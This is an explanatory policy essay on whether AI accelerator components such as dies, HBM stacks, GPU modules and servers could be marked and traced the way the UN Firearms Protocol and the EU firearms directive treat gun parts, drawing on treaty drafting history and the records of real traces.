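# Marking and tracing parts separately from finished systems: the UN Firearms Protocol and AI accelerators

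## What marks, records and traces do, and what an AI accelerator is made of

When a government regulates a product that people can build from parts sold separately, it has to decide which parts to identify individually. Gun law has dealt with this problem for decades. The UN Firearms Protocol, a treaty adopted in 2001 against the illicit manufacture and trafficking of guns, covers parts and components as well as whole weapons, but it requires a mark only on the whole weapon. AI accelerators, the specialised processors that companies use to train and run large AI models, now raise the same problem. The United States restricts exports of the most capable ones, and smugglers take them to buyers who cannot get a licence. Like a rifle, an accelerator can be taken apart. Its silicon, memory, circuit boards and server come from different firms, often in different countries, and several of these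 parts are also sold on their own.

### Marks, records and traces

Marking means putting a unique, lasting identifier on an item, usually at manufacture. Record-keeping means storing information on who made, sold, exported and received each identified item. In tracing, investigators who find an item follow its identifier through those records, from the maker to the last lawful holder.

The International Tracing Instrument of 2005 sets out the minimum terms UN member states agreed for marking small arms and keeping records of them. IANSA, an international network of small-arms campaign groups, summarises these terms in its 2021 briefing *Towards BMS7*. Makers mark each weapon with the manufacturer, the country and a serial number, and importing states add their own country and the year where they can. The marks have to be visible, readable, durable and recoverable. States keep manufacturing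 records for at least 30 years and all other records for at least 20.

In July 2024, after a gunman tried to kill Donald Trump at a rally in Butler, Pennsylvania, investigators recovered an AR-style rifle and asked the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), which runs the US National Tracing Center, to trace it. In an ordinary trace, staff search the maker's or importer's log of incoming and outgoing guns, then the wholesaler's, then the retail dealer's, until they reach the form that the buyer filled in at the shop (ATF 2023). The dealer that had sold the Butler rifle was out of business, but its records survived. ATF found the sale in them and passed the result to the FBI and the Secret Service in less than 30 minutes, according to a statement carried by KION, a California television station.

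A trace ends at the last recorded buyer, and investigators have to use ordinary detective work to find out who had the gun after that. The form for the rifle used by the Trump rally shooter named his father. *Rifle used by Trump rally shooter bought 11 years ago* (The Washington Post, 2024) cites a person familiar with the investigation, who said the father had bought it legally in 2013. Agents were on their way to interview him when another ATF unit supplied the intelligence that let them name the shooter (ATF, 2026).

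If the closed dealer's papers had been thrown away, the same serial number would have led only as far as the wholesaler. A mark is an arbitrary string, and it can identify a person only through a record that connects the two. The same ATF leaflet gives a second example. In January 2023 a gunman killed eleven people in Los Angeles County, and California's own system returned no result for a gun found at the scene. ATF then traced the gun using the same markings but different records, and found the suspect's name. ATF says that roughly 75% of the more than 600,000 trace requests it receives each year produce a usable lead, though this figure comes from a leaflet written to show that its tracing center works.

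Makers commonly number ammunition by lot, so thousands of cartridges share one identifier. IANSA notes that investigators can trace a lot delivered whole to a single army but struggle once a seller has divided it among several users. Most of the useful information is on the packaging, so it is lost when the cartridges leave the box. Any component whose only number is on its carton, or on the machine around it, likewise loses that number when it is removed.

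Tracking differs from tracing, although people often use the words interchangeably, and the International Tracing Instrument itself defines tracing as a kind of "systematic tracking". Here tracking means keeping up to date on where an item is and who holds it, before anything has gone wrong. The United States traces guns without tracking them. "There is no national registry," Neil Troppman, a program manager at the tracing center, told NBC Chicago, and Congress forbids ATF to build searchable digital records of sales. Each seller keeps its own log, and nobody consults it until police find a gun.

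Some proposals for AI chips would require much more. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that makers register every high-performance chip at manufacture. A central database would hold each chip's ownership history, transfers, location and declared purpose, and customs agencies would check shipments against the database. Under a tracing system, a seller writes and files one record per sale. A tracking system like this also depends on every later holder to keep reporting, including holders with a reason to lie.

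The case for accepting that burden is that a trace cannot begin until someone has found the item. Police find guns at crime scenes, but a diverted accelerator (one that has moved from an authorised buyer or place to an unauthorised one) may spend its whole working life in a private data center that no inspector enters. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, says in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* that once a chip has left port "there's really no way to locate it", and that in-person inspections "don't really happen". In the same article, Scott Best of Rambus, a chip-security firm, points out that people who divert chips have no interest in a clean history for them. Good marks and records would help an investigator who already had a smuggled accelerator, but would do little to help a government discover that one was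 missing.

### The layers of an accelerator

One example of an AI accelerator is NVIDIA's B200, a data-center graphics processing unit (GPU) from the company's Blackwell generation. *NVIDIA Blackwell B200 Processor Floorplan Analysis*, by the electronics teardown firm TechInsights, describes a teardown that began with a Supermicro server. The server contained an NVIDIA HGX B200 assembly with eight GPU packages, each of which held two computing dies. The newer B300 has the same layout of two dies and eight memory stacks.

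The die is the single piece of silicon, cut from a wafer, that does the computing. NVIDIA designs its dies but has no factories to make them. Henry Fund (2025), a student-run investment fund at the University of Iowa, lists NVIDIA's heavy reliance on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC among the risks of owning its shares. Bare dies go from the factory to a packaging line, and NVIDIA does not normally sell them in that form. Its data center products typically reach customers as "rack-scale systems, subsystems, or modules", according to *Business*, the opening part of its annual report for fiscal 2026.

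Many processor dies carry an electronic chip ID, a small register whose contents the maker sets permanently. A basic ID records the die's position on the wafer and a unique number, which Electronic Products & Technology (2017) explained lets engineers follow the die "from wafer to field". SC Magazine described the practice as far from universal but established in complex devices such as processors. Manufacturers use the ID largely to find out why chips fail. A tracing authority could do little with the number without the maker's list of where each die went.

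Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sit beside the computing dies. Each stack consists of several memory dies that work as one unit. The B200 uses the HBM3E generation, which SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron all ship, according to a Siemens design guide (2026). NVIDIA lists the B200's memory capacity as 180 GB per GPU. That capacity comes from eight stacks. Memory makers sell finished HBM stacks as separate products to firms that design quite different processors.

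It also has the best-documented identifier of any layer. An earlier edition of the HBM standard from JEDEC, the industry body that sets memory standards, requires each device to have a readable identification register. Four bits identify the manufacturer, with codes for Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron. Other fields give the place, year and week of manufacture, and 34 bits hold a serial number unique to the device, which allows about 17 billion values, enough for any manufacturer. HBM3 kept the identification instruction, judging by the features that Cadence, a maker of chip-design software, lists for its HBM3 verification product, and HBM3E very probably kept it too. Unlike a label, the register can be read only through an electrical connection to a test port.

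A package joins the two computing dies and the eight memory stacks in one sealed unit. *NVIDIA GPU Architectures Series*, a set of explanatory slides, describes small silicon bridges that connect the dies to each other and to the memory. TechInsights gives the package's designation as GB100-886N-A1, a type code that many packages share. The identifier for the individual unit is electronic. NVIDIA's documentation for its management software defines a "GPU UUID", a globally unique and unchangeable code that corresponds to no physical label, and a 64-bit per-device identifier. Software treats the two dies as one GPU, so one UUID covers both.

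The package is mounted on its own small board to form a module, which a technician can pull out and replace. Modules are bought and sold, and a printed number appears at this level. In a guide for owners, NVIDIA (2023) explains that each of its GPUs has a visible serial number on a sticker, with a bar code for scanners. The owner can also read the number through NVIDIA's driver software or through the small management computer that many servers contain for remote administration, so the board must hold a stored copy of it.

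Stored serial numbers do not always identify a single GPU. Several GPUs on one board may share a board serial number, so NVIDIA recommends the UUID to administrators who need a consistent reference. A contributor to *Nvidia gpu serial numbers*, a thread on the company's developer forum, found that NVIDIA's software reported no serial number for any gaming card in the readouts posted online. This is only one user's survey, but the explanation offered is sensible. Many different firms assemble gaming cards around NVIDIA's chips, and nobody coordinates the numbering among them.

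Eight modules plug into a baseboard, a 32-kilogram assembly that also carries the switches linking the GPUs to each other. In its July 2025 carbon footprint summary for the HGX B200, NVIDIA treats chip fabrication, packaging, GPU assembly and baseboard assembly as separate operations, with data from the suppliers of each. The baseboard has its own part number and serial number. A server maker then adds ordinary processors, cooling, power supplies and a metal chassis, and gives the chassis its own serial number. NVIDIA's direct customers include server makers, system integrators and distributors, so NVIDIA may not be the company that sells the accelerator to its user. NVIDIA's and the server maker's records then hold different numbers for the same hardware, and an investigator needs both records.

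### A shipment of 1,000 servers

Suppose an exporter ships 1,000 servers, each with eight B200 modules, as in NVIDIA's DGX B200, which has 1,440 GB of GPU memory in total. If the law required a record for every item at every layer, the number of records would grow as follows.

| Layer | Per server | In the shipment | Running total of records | Usual identifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | Chassis serial number from the server maker |
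| Baseboard | 1 | 1,000 | 2,000 | Serial number stored on the board |
| Module | 8 | 8,000 | 10,000 | Serial number on a sticker and in software |
| Package | 8 | 8,000 | 18,000 | GPU UUID, in software only |
| Computing die | 16 | 16,000 | 34,000 | Electronic chip ID, where the maker includes one |
| HBM stack | 64 | 64,000 | 98,000 | Serial number in the stack's register |

Recording only the servers would take 1,000 records. Recording parts down to the module would take ten times as many, and down to the memory stack nearly a hundred times as many, or 98,000. Two-thirds of those 98,000 records are for memory, which does none of the computing. Each stack in a B200 contains eight memory dies, so recording the dies too would add another 512,000.

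A database can easily store 98,000 lines, but keeping them accurate is harder because the items move independently. When a technician replaces a failed module, twelve items leave the server together (the module, one package, two dies and eight stacks), and twelve others take their place. If the records state which part sits inside which, the technician needs to change only the link between module and baseboard, and the recorded location of every part inside the module updates with it. Without those links, the technician has to correct two dozen entries and will probably miss some.

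The chip industry already has a format for such links. Huntley's *Traceability and Security across the Supply Chain* describes E142, a standard from SEMI, the semiconductor equipment and materials association. E142 can describe an assembly from the wafer through the multi-die package to the finished system, and connect each outgoing product to the parts that came in. A factory can use it internally right away. SEMI also began to draft a standard for recording who held an item as it passed from firm to firm, but decided to build agreement among companies and other standards bodies first. A tracing authority would need this missing standard most, since a gun trace consists of those handovers. Semiconductor Engineering warns that companies used to guard valuable production runs by sending employees to follow the chips and account for every sealed crate, but that this approach becomes "completely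 unwieldy" when a product combines several dies from several sources.

### Three tests for a part worth marking

A regulator could mark every layer, only the server, or something in between. Three tests help with this choice by comparing the layers, though they have no legal standing.

The first condition for a part to be worth marking is that the system cannot work without it. The computing dies and the memory meet this condition, but the chassis does not. NVIDIA sells the baseboard for other firms to build servers around, so a smuggler who discards one chassis can find another.

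The part should also have few other uses. Capacitors are as essential to the baseboard as GPUs are, but the same capacitors go into washing machines, and a rule that covered them would make the useful records hard to find among useless ones. The server's two Intel processors also have too many other uses. A B200 computing die passes this test easily because it has hardly any use outside an accelerator. HBM is a less clear case because it is a standard component that any designer with a suitable interface can use, yet demand for it comes overwhelmingly from AI and other high-performance computing. These two tests are close to the Protocol's definition of a gun part, an element designed specifically for a firearm and essential to its operation.

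The last test is whether the mark survives when the part is removed and reassembled. Gun regulators have faced this problem with modular weapons, whose owners can swap major pieces, and IANSA observes that such weapons need marks on several parts. On an accelerator, the sticker is the weakest mark because anyone can peel it off. The serial number stored on the module's board lasts longer, but a workshop that moves the package to a new board leaves that number behind. An identifier inside the silicon stays with the silicon even when the board is replaced.

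The UUID is more durable than a sticker but takes longer to read. States asked for visible marks on guns so that a police officer could read them on the spot. A customs officer who opens a crate of modules can scan the stickers in minutes, but has to install a module in a working server with the right driver to read its UUID. A module therefore easily passes the first two tests, and whether it passes the third depends on which of its numbers the exporter recorded.

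## The UN Firearms Protocol: parts are licensed, but only the firearm must be marked

The first two of those tests follow the United Nations' *Protocol against the Illicit Manufacturing of and Trafficking in Firearms* (2001), which supplements the UN Convention against Transnational Organized Crime. States that join the Protocol promise to pass laws on making, selling, shipping and recording guns. The Protocol's title, statement of purpose and most of its articles name "parts and components" alongside firearms, but Article 8, which sets the marking duty, applies only to firearms. The common summary that parts must carry marks too is therefore wrong.

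### Which parts the Protocol covers

Article 3(b) defines parts and components as original or replacement elements "specifically designed for a firearm and essential to its operation". It lists the barrel, the frame or receiver (the body of the gun that holds the firing mechanism), the slide or cylinder, and the bolt or breech block. The definition also includes silencers, which a gun does not need to fire.

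A part must be both specifically designed for a firearm and essential to its operation. A general-purpose screw in a pistol fails the first condition. A rifle stock may fit only one model, but it fails the second because the rifle can fire without it. A bare frame counts as a part and not as a firearm, because Article 3(a) limits "firearm" to portable weapons with a barrel.

If "AI accelerator" replaces "firearm", the definition covers a B200 computing die but probably not a stack of HBM, which is essential but has other uses. Silencers are specific to guns but not essential to them, so the drafters named them in the definition. A chip rule that borrowed this definition would also have to name HBM to cover it.

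### Licences and offences

Under Article 3(d), illicit manufacturing includes assembly. Making or assembling guns is illicit if the parts were trafficked, if the maker has no licence, or if the finished firearm is left unmarked. A workshop that only assembles guns therefore breaks the rule on trafficked parts if it knowingly fits smuggled barrels to smuggled frames, even if it holds a licence and stamps a new serial number on every gun.

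A similar rule for chips would cover a workshop that solders smuggled GPU packages to new boards. But to convict the owner, a prosecutor would have to prove that the packages were smuggled. Without serial numbers on the packages, the prosecutor would have to rely on invoices, messages or witnesses.

Article 3(d) also lets each state license the manufacture of parts "in accordance with domestic law", so the state can decide how strictly to do so, and arguably whether to do so at all.

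Article 3(e) defines illicit trafficking as moving firearms, parts or ammunition from one member state to another when any member state concerned has not authorised it. Moving unmarked firearms is also trafficking, even when authorised. The definition doesn't extend this rule to unmarked parts, so moving them is trafficking only if a member state concerned has not authorised it.

Article 5 requires states to criminalise intentional illicit manufacturing and trafficking, including of parts. States must also criminalise falsifying or illicitly removing a mark, but only a mark that Article 8 requires on a firearm. If a maker chooses to number its barrels and a dealer grinds the numbers off, the Protocol does not require the state to treat that as a crime, though national law may.

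To implement the Protocol, Hong Kong officials proposed a separate offence of illicit manufacturing in a paper for the Hong Kong Legislative Council (2025). The offence would cover component parts and apply whatever the maker's purpose. The current ordinance punishes people who make firearms as a trade or business without a dealer's licence, with up to ten years in prison.

For exports and imports, Article 10 treats parts like whole guns. Suppose a factory wants to export 1,000 pistol barrels. Before its government issues an export licence, it has to verify that the importing state has issued an import licence and that every transit state has said in writing that it does not object. The documents list the countries involved, the final recipient, and the description and quantity of the goods. If the exporting state asks, the importing state has to confirm that the shipment arrived.

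None of these documents has to identify individual barrels. If 50 barrels disappear on the way, the importer can discover the loss by counting. If police later find a barrel of the same type in a suspect's pistol, they cannot tell whether it is one of the 50. A similar licence for the shipment of 8,000 modules described earlier would state the model and quantity. Customs officers could check that all the modules had arrived, but nobody could use the licence to tell a diverted module from a legal one.

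### Records, marks and traces

Article 7 requires states to ensure that the information needed to trace and identify firearms is kept for at least ten years. It extends this to parts "where appropriate and feasible", but the Protocol defines neither term. The information must include the marks required by Article 8, which does not require marks on parts. For international transactions, it must also include the licence dates, the countries involved, the final recipient, and the description and quantity of the goods. A state that decides to keep records on parts can therefore comply by recording consignments rather than individual parts.

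Article 8 requires a mark on a firearm at three points in its life:

- **At manufacture.** The mark gives the maker's name, the country or place of manufacture and a serial number. A state may instead keep a system of simple geometric symbols combined with a code, provided that every state can tell from it where the gun was made.
- **At import.** A simple mark identifies the importing country and, where possible, the year. If the gun has no unique mark, it must get one. States may exempt temporary imports for lawful purposes.
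- **On release from government stocks to permanent civilian use.** The mark identifies the country that released the gun.

The maker has to put the number on some part of the gun, so in practice one part of every gun is marked. Article 8 does not specify which part, although under the later International Tracing Instrument it should be an essential or structural one, such as the frame or receiver. A barrel removed from a gun marked on the frame has no number, just as a module removed from a server is separated from the serial number on the chassis. The duty to mark also begins only when someone makes a complete firearm, so a company that makes only barrels does not have to mark them. An equivalent rule for accelerators would apply only to the server maker, not to the firms that make the dies, memory and modules.

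The rules for seized goods have the same gap. Article 6 requires states to destroy illicit firearms, parts and ammunition unless officials authorise another form of disposal. In that case, the firearms must be marked, and the state must record how it disposed of the firearms and ammunition. These conditions do not mention parts, so an authority could sell confiscated barrels without marking them or recording the sale.

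Article 9, on deactivated guns, is stricter about parts. It applies to states that no longer treat a disabled gun as a firearm. These states must prevent illicit reactivation, on the principle that all essential parts must be permanently inoperable and impossible to remove, replace or modify in a way that would let the gun fire again. The drafters evidently understood that a disabled gun can still contain usable parts. So can a scrapped server, whose eight modules may still work even if the chassis is worthless. A rule modelled on Article 9 would require the owner to destroy the modules as well.

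Article 3(f) defines tracing as the systematic tracking of firearms and, "where possible", their parts from manufacturer to purchaser. Article 12 obliges states to cooperate in tracing both and to respond promptly to requests, within their available means. A state cannot ignore a foreign request about a barrel, but if the barrel has no number, officials will usually have nothing to look up.

| Duty of the state | Firearms | Parts and components |
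|---|---|---|
| License manufacture (Article 3) | Yes | As domestic law provides |
| Punish illicit manufacturing and trafficking (5) | Yes | Yes |
| Punish the falsifying or removal of marks (5) | Yes | No |
| Confiscate illicit items (6) | Yes | Yes |
| Ensure ten years of records (7) | Yes | Where appropriate and feasible |
| Require a unique mark at manufacture (8) | Yes | No |
| Require marks at import and on release from government stocks (8) | Yes | No |
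| Prevent reactivation (9) | Yes, where the state no longer treats the gun as a firearm | Yes, for the essential parts of such a gun |
| License exports and imports (10) | Yes | Yes |
| Cooperate in tracing (3 and 12) | Yes | Where possible |

### How the rules on parts took shape

According to International Alert (2000), a peacebuilding charity, the UN's crime commission in Vienna began negotiating the protocol in April 1998. The Ad Hoc Committee took over in January 1999, starting from a Canadian draft. The United Nations' *Revised draft Protocol against the Illicit Manufacturing of and Trafficking in Firearms* (1999) records many of the delegations' positions in footnotes to its versions of July 1999, December 1999, February 2000 and December 2000.

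The Canadian draft used the term "other related materials" instead of "parts and components", which covered parts essential to a gun's operation and accessories that made the gun more lethal. Several governments objected in the United Nations' *Proposals and Contributions Received from Governments* (1998). The United Kingdom pointed out that small screws and springs might be essential if they held everything together, but they also had other uses. A firing pin was certainly essential, but a gun's owner could replace it with "a common item such as a nail". British officials therefore wanted to drop the condition that a part be essential.

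The United States also wanted to drop it, but for a different reason. American officials said a gun could arguably expel a projectile without its stock, its trigger or even its barrel, so a strict reader might conclude that almost no part was essential. They proposed to cover "any component, part or replacement part of a firearm". Mexico's proposal was broader and also covered any accessory that could be attached to a gun. Japan asked the committee to specify which parts the treaty should include, and later proposed listing the barrel, frame, cylinder and slide.

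In October 1999 most delegations wanted general wording that included all the major parts of a gun and left out the minor ones. The United States suggested testing instead whether a part was unique to firearms or identifiable as a firearm part. The final definition looks like a compromise. "Specifically designed for a firearm" is close to the American test and excludes the screws and springs Britain had mentioned, while "essential to its operation" comes from the Canadian draft. The wording on silencers closely follows a British suggestion. The definition covers a factory-made firing pin but still doesn't cover a nail used to replace it. Chip controls could have the same gap if smugglers can replace a controlled part with an ordinary one.

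The Canadian draft defined "firearm" to include "any frame or receiver" of a barrelled weapon. Since the article on marking applied to each firearm at manufacture, a factory would have had to mark every frame, including those it sold separately. The United States proposed deleting these words. This is surprising because American law itself treats a frame or receiver as a firearm, and the footnotes don't explain the proposal. By February 2000 the phrase was gone from the definition, and the final text lists frames and receivers as parts.

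The four revised drafts contain no other proposal to mark parts, including barrels, slides and bolts. Turkey and Ukraine did suggest marking ammunition, and Mexico wanted marks on grenades, rocket launchers and similar devices, "if possible". Switzerland warned against overloading the marking requirement, and in January 2000 many delegations worried about the cost and technical feasibility of marking a whole gun a second time at import.

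By October 2000 the dispute over marking concerned military guns. China said it would have serious difficulty with the Protocol unless the text excluded firearms made solely for a state's own forces. Other delegations replied that guns pass from military stockpiles into the illicit trade and should be marked before that happens. Delegations also disagreed about whether anyone should be able to interpret the marks, or only the authorities of the country that made the gun. The geometric symbols in the final Article 8 look like a compromise on the second question, since they show a foreign investigator which country to ask even if the investigator can't decode the rest of the mark.

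A footnote to the United Nations draft of December 1999 is the best evidence of why parts got weaker duties. Some delegations understood tracing as following a particular gun from owner to owner by its serial number. Others used the word more loosely, for any technical or investigative help, and wanted it to include parts and ammunition. Some delegations, which the footnote does not name, objected that tracing parts would require additional marking and record-keeping that they considered impracticable.

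The rule on records changed in a similar way. Until the end of 1999, the draft article covered only firearms. In January 2000, the United States proposed adding parts and ammunition. Some delegations feared that keeping records of ammunition would lead to marking it, which they thought impracticable, so Italy suggested the words "as appropriate". The United Nations draft of December 2000 has "where appropriate and feasible" for both parts and ammunition, and "where possible" in the definition of tracing. No footnote explains either phrase. Given the earlier objections, they were most likely concessions made to get parts included at all, but this is an inference.

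The objection about marking is much weaker for AI chips. The delegations were thinking of stamps on metal, and of records that the Sudanese delegation said developing countries would struggle to computerise. Factories already give each HBM stack and each GPU an electronic number for their own purposes, so a chip regulator would not need to require a new mark. The objection about records still applies, because somebody has to record who received each numbered part, and numbering the parts does not make a reseller in a third country keep those records.

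The drafters also considered the product when deciding how long records must be kept. Mexico, the United States and Syria supported five years. Most delegations wanted longer, because guns are durable and police may need to trace them decades later, but they accepted ten years as a compromise. An accelerator loses its value much sooner than a rifle, so ten years of records would probably cover most of its useful life.

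### Transfers between governments

Under Article 4(2), the Protocol does not apply to state-to-state transactions, or to state transfers where applying it would prejudice a member's right to act in the interest of national security, consistent with the UN Charter.

In October 1999 delegations generally supported excluding deals between states from the Protocol, because they saw these as a matter of arms control, not crime. Most thought the exclusion should cover transfers between governments but not sales by state-owned arms manufacturers. One delegation wanted to exempt any deal with a state as a party, but others replied that this would exempt everything a government bought. A working group later proposed a note for the official records that would have limited "state-to-state transactions" to those that states carry out in a sovereign capacity.

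On that reading, a chip treaty with the same exclusion would still cover a company that sold accelerators to a foreign ministry, because the seller is not a state. It would also cover a private smuggler whose final customer was an army. It would not cover a government that supplied servers directly to another government, even if the second government then passed them on. The national security exception could be a bigger problem for chips than for pistols, because the United States restricts exports of advanced accelerators on national security grounds, and any government could cite the same grounds to keep its own transfers out of the system.

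Article 4(1) also limits the Protocol's rules on investigation and prosecution to offences that cross borders and involve an organised criminal group. The preventive duties, including licensing, record-keeping and marking, do not depend on finding such a group. This division suits chips fairly well, because a regulator needs the records before anyone knows a crime has taken place.

### Which countries belong

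The Protocol entered into force on 3 July 2005. It had 123 parties by mid-2024, and United Nations treaty records later listed 126 parties and 52 signatories. The European Union is a party in its own right, following the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision of 11 February 2014*. China joined in 2023. The United States, whose delegation proposed much of the wording on parts, is not a party.

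A chip treaty with the same parties as the Protocol would leave out the United States, where NVIDIA designs its accelerators. It would also leave out Taiwan, where TSMC makes the dies, because Taiwan is not a member of the United Nations. A chip treaty could have different parties, but if it defined trafficking as the Protocol does, its coverage would depend on who they were. Article 3(e) covers goods that move from or across the territory of one party to that of another. A crate of gun barrels shipped directly from the United States to China therefore falls outside the definition, although China is a party. If the crate passes through a third country that is a party, the definition applies.

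Japan raised a related problem in 1998. It wanted the licensing rules to also cover trade with countries outside the treaty and transit through them, to reduce what it called "detour exports". The final Article 10 partly does this. It requires a member state to check that "the importing States" have issued licences, and that phrase is not limited to members. But an exporting country outside the treaty has no such duty. A trafficker can therefore look for a supplier in a non-member state, and investigators who later want that supplier's records cannot rely on Article 12, which binds only member states.

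States could extend the duties on parts without renegotiating the whole treaty. A United Nations working group on firearms, where experts compare national practice, can recommend ways to implement the Protocol better. It could encourage members to keep records on more kinds of parts, which the Protocol's wording "where appropriate and feasible" already allows. A binding duty to mark parts would need an amendment, which would bind only the states that accept it. Any member can already require such marks under its own law.

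## The European Union's rule that essential gun parts carry their own marks

The European Union is a party to the Protocol but goes further by requiring marks on parts. Its firearms directive is the closest law to the part-by-part marking that a chip regulator might consider. A directive sets a result that every member country must reach through its own legislation, and countries may be stricter. This one began as the Council of the European Union's *Council Directive 91/477/EEC* (1991). EU lawmakers rewrote its marking rules in 2017, after the terrorist attacks of 2015, and later reissued the amended text as the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2021/555* (2021). It covers civilian guns but not weapons that armed forces, police or public authorities acquire.

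### Which parts need a mark, and what goes on it

The directive calls the parts it regulates "essential components": the frame, the receiver (upper or lower), the barrel, the slide, the cylinder, the bolt and the breech block. The Protocol covers any part that is specific to guns and essential to them, and its list only gives examples. The directive covers only the parts it lists, so a manufacturer can see at once whether a part is included. It leaves out firing pins and triggers, as well as silencers, which the European Commission, the EU's executive, had proposed to include. A closed list of accelerator parts would be just as easy to apply, but lawmakers would have to amend it whenever designers moved the computing into a new kind of part.

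Each component belongs to the same legal category as the gun it is made for. If a pistol needs a permit, a barrel made for it is also in the permit category, even when the barrel is not attached to a gun.

Article 4 requires a "clear, permanent and unique marking" that shows the maker or brand, the place and year of manufacture, a serial number (which may include the year) and, where feasible, the model. If a part is too small for all this, a serial number or other code is enough. An investigator who finds such a part may have to work out the maker from its design before anyone can look up the code.

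The maker must mark the part without delay after manufacture, and at the latest before it goes on the market. Importers must do so without delay after import. A factory that makes only barrels therefore has to mark them, which the Protocol does not require. The EU rule covers guns and parts made or imported since 14 September 2018. Guns last for decades, so police will keep finding older barrels without a number. A similar rule for accelerators would cover most of the machines in use much sooner.

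Every country must also keep a computerised register. The mark on the frame or receiver is the gun's unique identifier, and if other components carry different marks, officials file those under the same record. Dealers and brokers keep their own registers of every gun and component they receive or pass on, with the names and addresses of the supplier and the buyer. They must report these transactions electronically to the authorities, who update the national register immediately. The authorities keep the records for 30 years after the gun or part is destroyed.

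Under Article 4(6), countries must be able to link every firearm to its owner "at any moment". This is limited tracking, since the register records a gun's current owner but not its location. Article 4(6) does not mention components, so the authorities may know less about a loose barrel than about a pistol.

### The dispute over parts sold separately

In 2015 the Commission proposed that countries ensure the marking and registration of "any firearm or part placed on the market". The proposal's next paragraph set out the contents of the mark only for an assembled firearm, and required that mark to be on the receiver. A barrel maker would have known that a barrel needed a mark, but not what to engrave on it.

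The European Parliament's internal market committee replied in 2016 with a set of amendments, beginning with *Compromise Amendment 1*, that called for marks on "each assembled firearm and each separately sold essential component". A maker would have had to mark a part at manufacture only if it intended to sell that part separately, and one mark on the frame or receiver would have been enough for an assembled gun. The committee also wrote the allowance for very small parts. An earlier draft, *Agreed Compromises*, records that political groups from the left to the Eurosceptic right had accepted the marking text in principle, so the disagreement seems to have been more between the institutions than between the parties.

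Both sides appealed to traceability. The Commission wanted marks that were hard to erase and common rules on which components should have them. The committee argued that its version would make guns and parts easier to trace and help them move freely within the EU. The amendments contain no argument about cost, but the committee's rule would have saved money by requiring fewer marks. For 1,000 pistols, each with a frame, a barrel and a slide, it would have required 1,000 marks, while a rule for every essential component requires 3,000. As long as the pistols stay whole, the other 2,000 marks add little, because the mark on the frame already identifies the gun.

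Those marks become useful when someone takes a pistol apart. Under the committee's rule, a factory could have left a barrel unmarked because it planned to sell the barrel as part of a pistol. The barrel would still have been unmarked years later, when an owner or a thief sold it separately.

In the final text, the European Parliament and Council required marks on "any such firearm, or any essential component, placed on the market". They dropped the condition that components be sold separately and kept the allowance for small parts. The word "or" leaves some room to argue that a mark on the gun is enough, but the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Directive (EU) 2019/68* (2019), which sets the technical standard for marks, describes the duty as covering components "whether part of a firearm or placed separately on the market".

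The adopted directive also includes components in both the national register and dealers' own registers. The committee's draft would have made dealers report sales of components, but its rules on what the registers must contain described only whole firearms. Under that draft, police could have found a number on a barrel and had no register entry to match it with.

A rule based on separate sale would give odd results for accelerators. Every HBM stack would need a mark, because memory makers sell the stacks to other firms. A module that left the factory inside a server would not, although a smuggler can pull it out and sell it. In the shipment of 1,000 servers described earlier, the committee's approach would require a mark on each server but on none of the 8,000 modules inside. The approach in the final text would require marks on the modules too, if the law listed them as essential.

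### A pistol with a new barrel and slide

Suppose a factory makes a pistol in 2020 and engraves the number 4471 on its frame, barrel and slide. A target shooter buys it from a dealer. The national register then lists the pistol under that number, with its model, its supplier and the shooter's name and address. The barrel and slide do not need separate entries because they carry the same number as the frame.

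In 2026 the shooter wears out both parts and buys a new barrel, B-902, and a new slide, S-318. The dealer enters them in the shop's register with the names of the supplier and the buyer, and reports the sale. The authorities add both numbers to the record for pistol 4471. The shooter can fit the parts at home because the directive lets people other than dealers replace worn parts. If police later find slide S-318 on a different frame, they will find the shooter's name by searching the register.

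The old barrel and slide still carry the number 4471. If the shooter trades them in, the dealer must record receiving them, and the authorities learn that the shop has these parts while the shooter still has the frame. If the shooter puts them in a drawer instead, there is no transaction for the dealer to report. The register must include modifications to a gun only if they change its legal category, which a like-for-like replacement does not. The record then lists the new barrel and slide but does not show that the old ones still exist. The directive is only a minimum, so national law may require the owner to report more.

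Suppose a thief takes the old barrel and police find it in another gun. They can still trace the number 4471 to the shooter, who can explain what happened, but they may at first search for the whole pistol, which isn't missing. If the factory had given each part its own number, the register would list two barrels under one pistol, and an official could see that one must be somewhere else. GPUs that share a board serial number pose the same problem once someone separates them.

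### How the rule has worked

Many member countries were late to put the directive into national law. The European Commission's report *The application of Directive (EU) 2021/555* (2021) counted 80 open legal cases against them in August 2021 over the directive and its technical standards, all because governments had not notified the Commission of their national laws. By then 25 of the 27 countries, all except Luxembourg and Slovenia, had adopted the marking rules. Twenty-three had adopted the rules on registers and the exchange of information, but only 18 had adopted the technical standard for marks.

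These figures are counts of laws and do not show how many gun parts were marked. Because of the delays, the Commission could not fully check whether the national laws matched the directive, and it had already found some that did not.

Under the European Commission's rules, letters and digits must be at least 1.6 mm high, though they can be smaller on very small components. If a frame is made of a material such as plastic, the maker embeds a marked metal plate that cannot be removed without destroying part of the frame. Countries may allow other techniques that are equally clear and permanent.

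The 2019 version had no minimum depth for marks. Depth matters because forensic examiners need to recover numbers that criminals have filed off. National requirements ranged from 0.02 mm to 0.08 mm, and governments could not agree on a common figure, mostly for commercial reasons, according to the European Commission. The Commission's *Commission Implementing Directive (EU) 2024/325* (2024) set a minimum of 0.0762 mm (three thousandths of an inch) to match the standards of the United States and Canada, the main export markets for civilian guns. The Commission judged this depth feasible and harmless to the durability of the parts. Countries had until 22 July 2025 to adopt it, so for nearly seven years after the marking rule took effect, manufacturers could legally use shallower marks in some countries.

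The Commission also looked at electronic alternatives in 2021. It knew of no member country that used QR codes to monitor guns, and it noted that police or customs officers cannot read such a code without a device. It considered radio tags too insecure to introduce across the EU. Officers would also need a device to read a GPU's UUID.

Some sellers avoided the rule by leaving parts unfinished. The 2021 report describes imports of pistol frames and rifle barrels that were about 80% complete. Sellers outside the EU sent them by parcel, did not declare them as essential components, and enclosed instructions for finishing them with ordinary tools. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2025/41* (2025), which governs trade with countries outside the EU, will allow only licensed dealers and brokers to apply to import these semi-finished parts. It will also bar importers from releasing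 unmarked guns and components onto the EU market, except that dealers may mark them without delay after release. Both rules apply from 12 February 2029, more than seven years after the Commission's report. Sellers could similarly avoid a chip rule that began at the finished module by selling unmounted packages.

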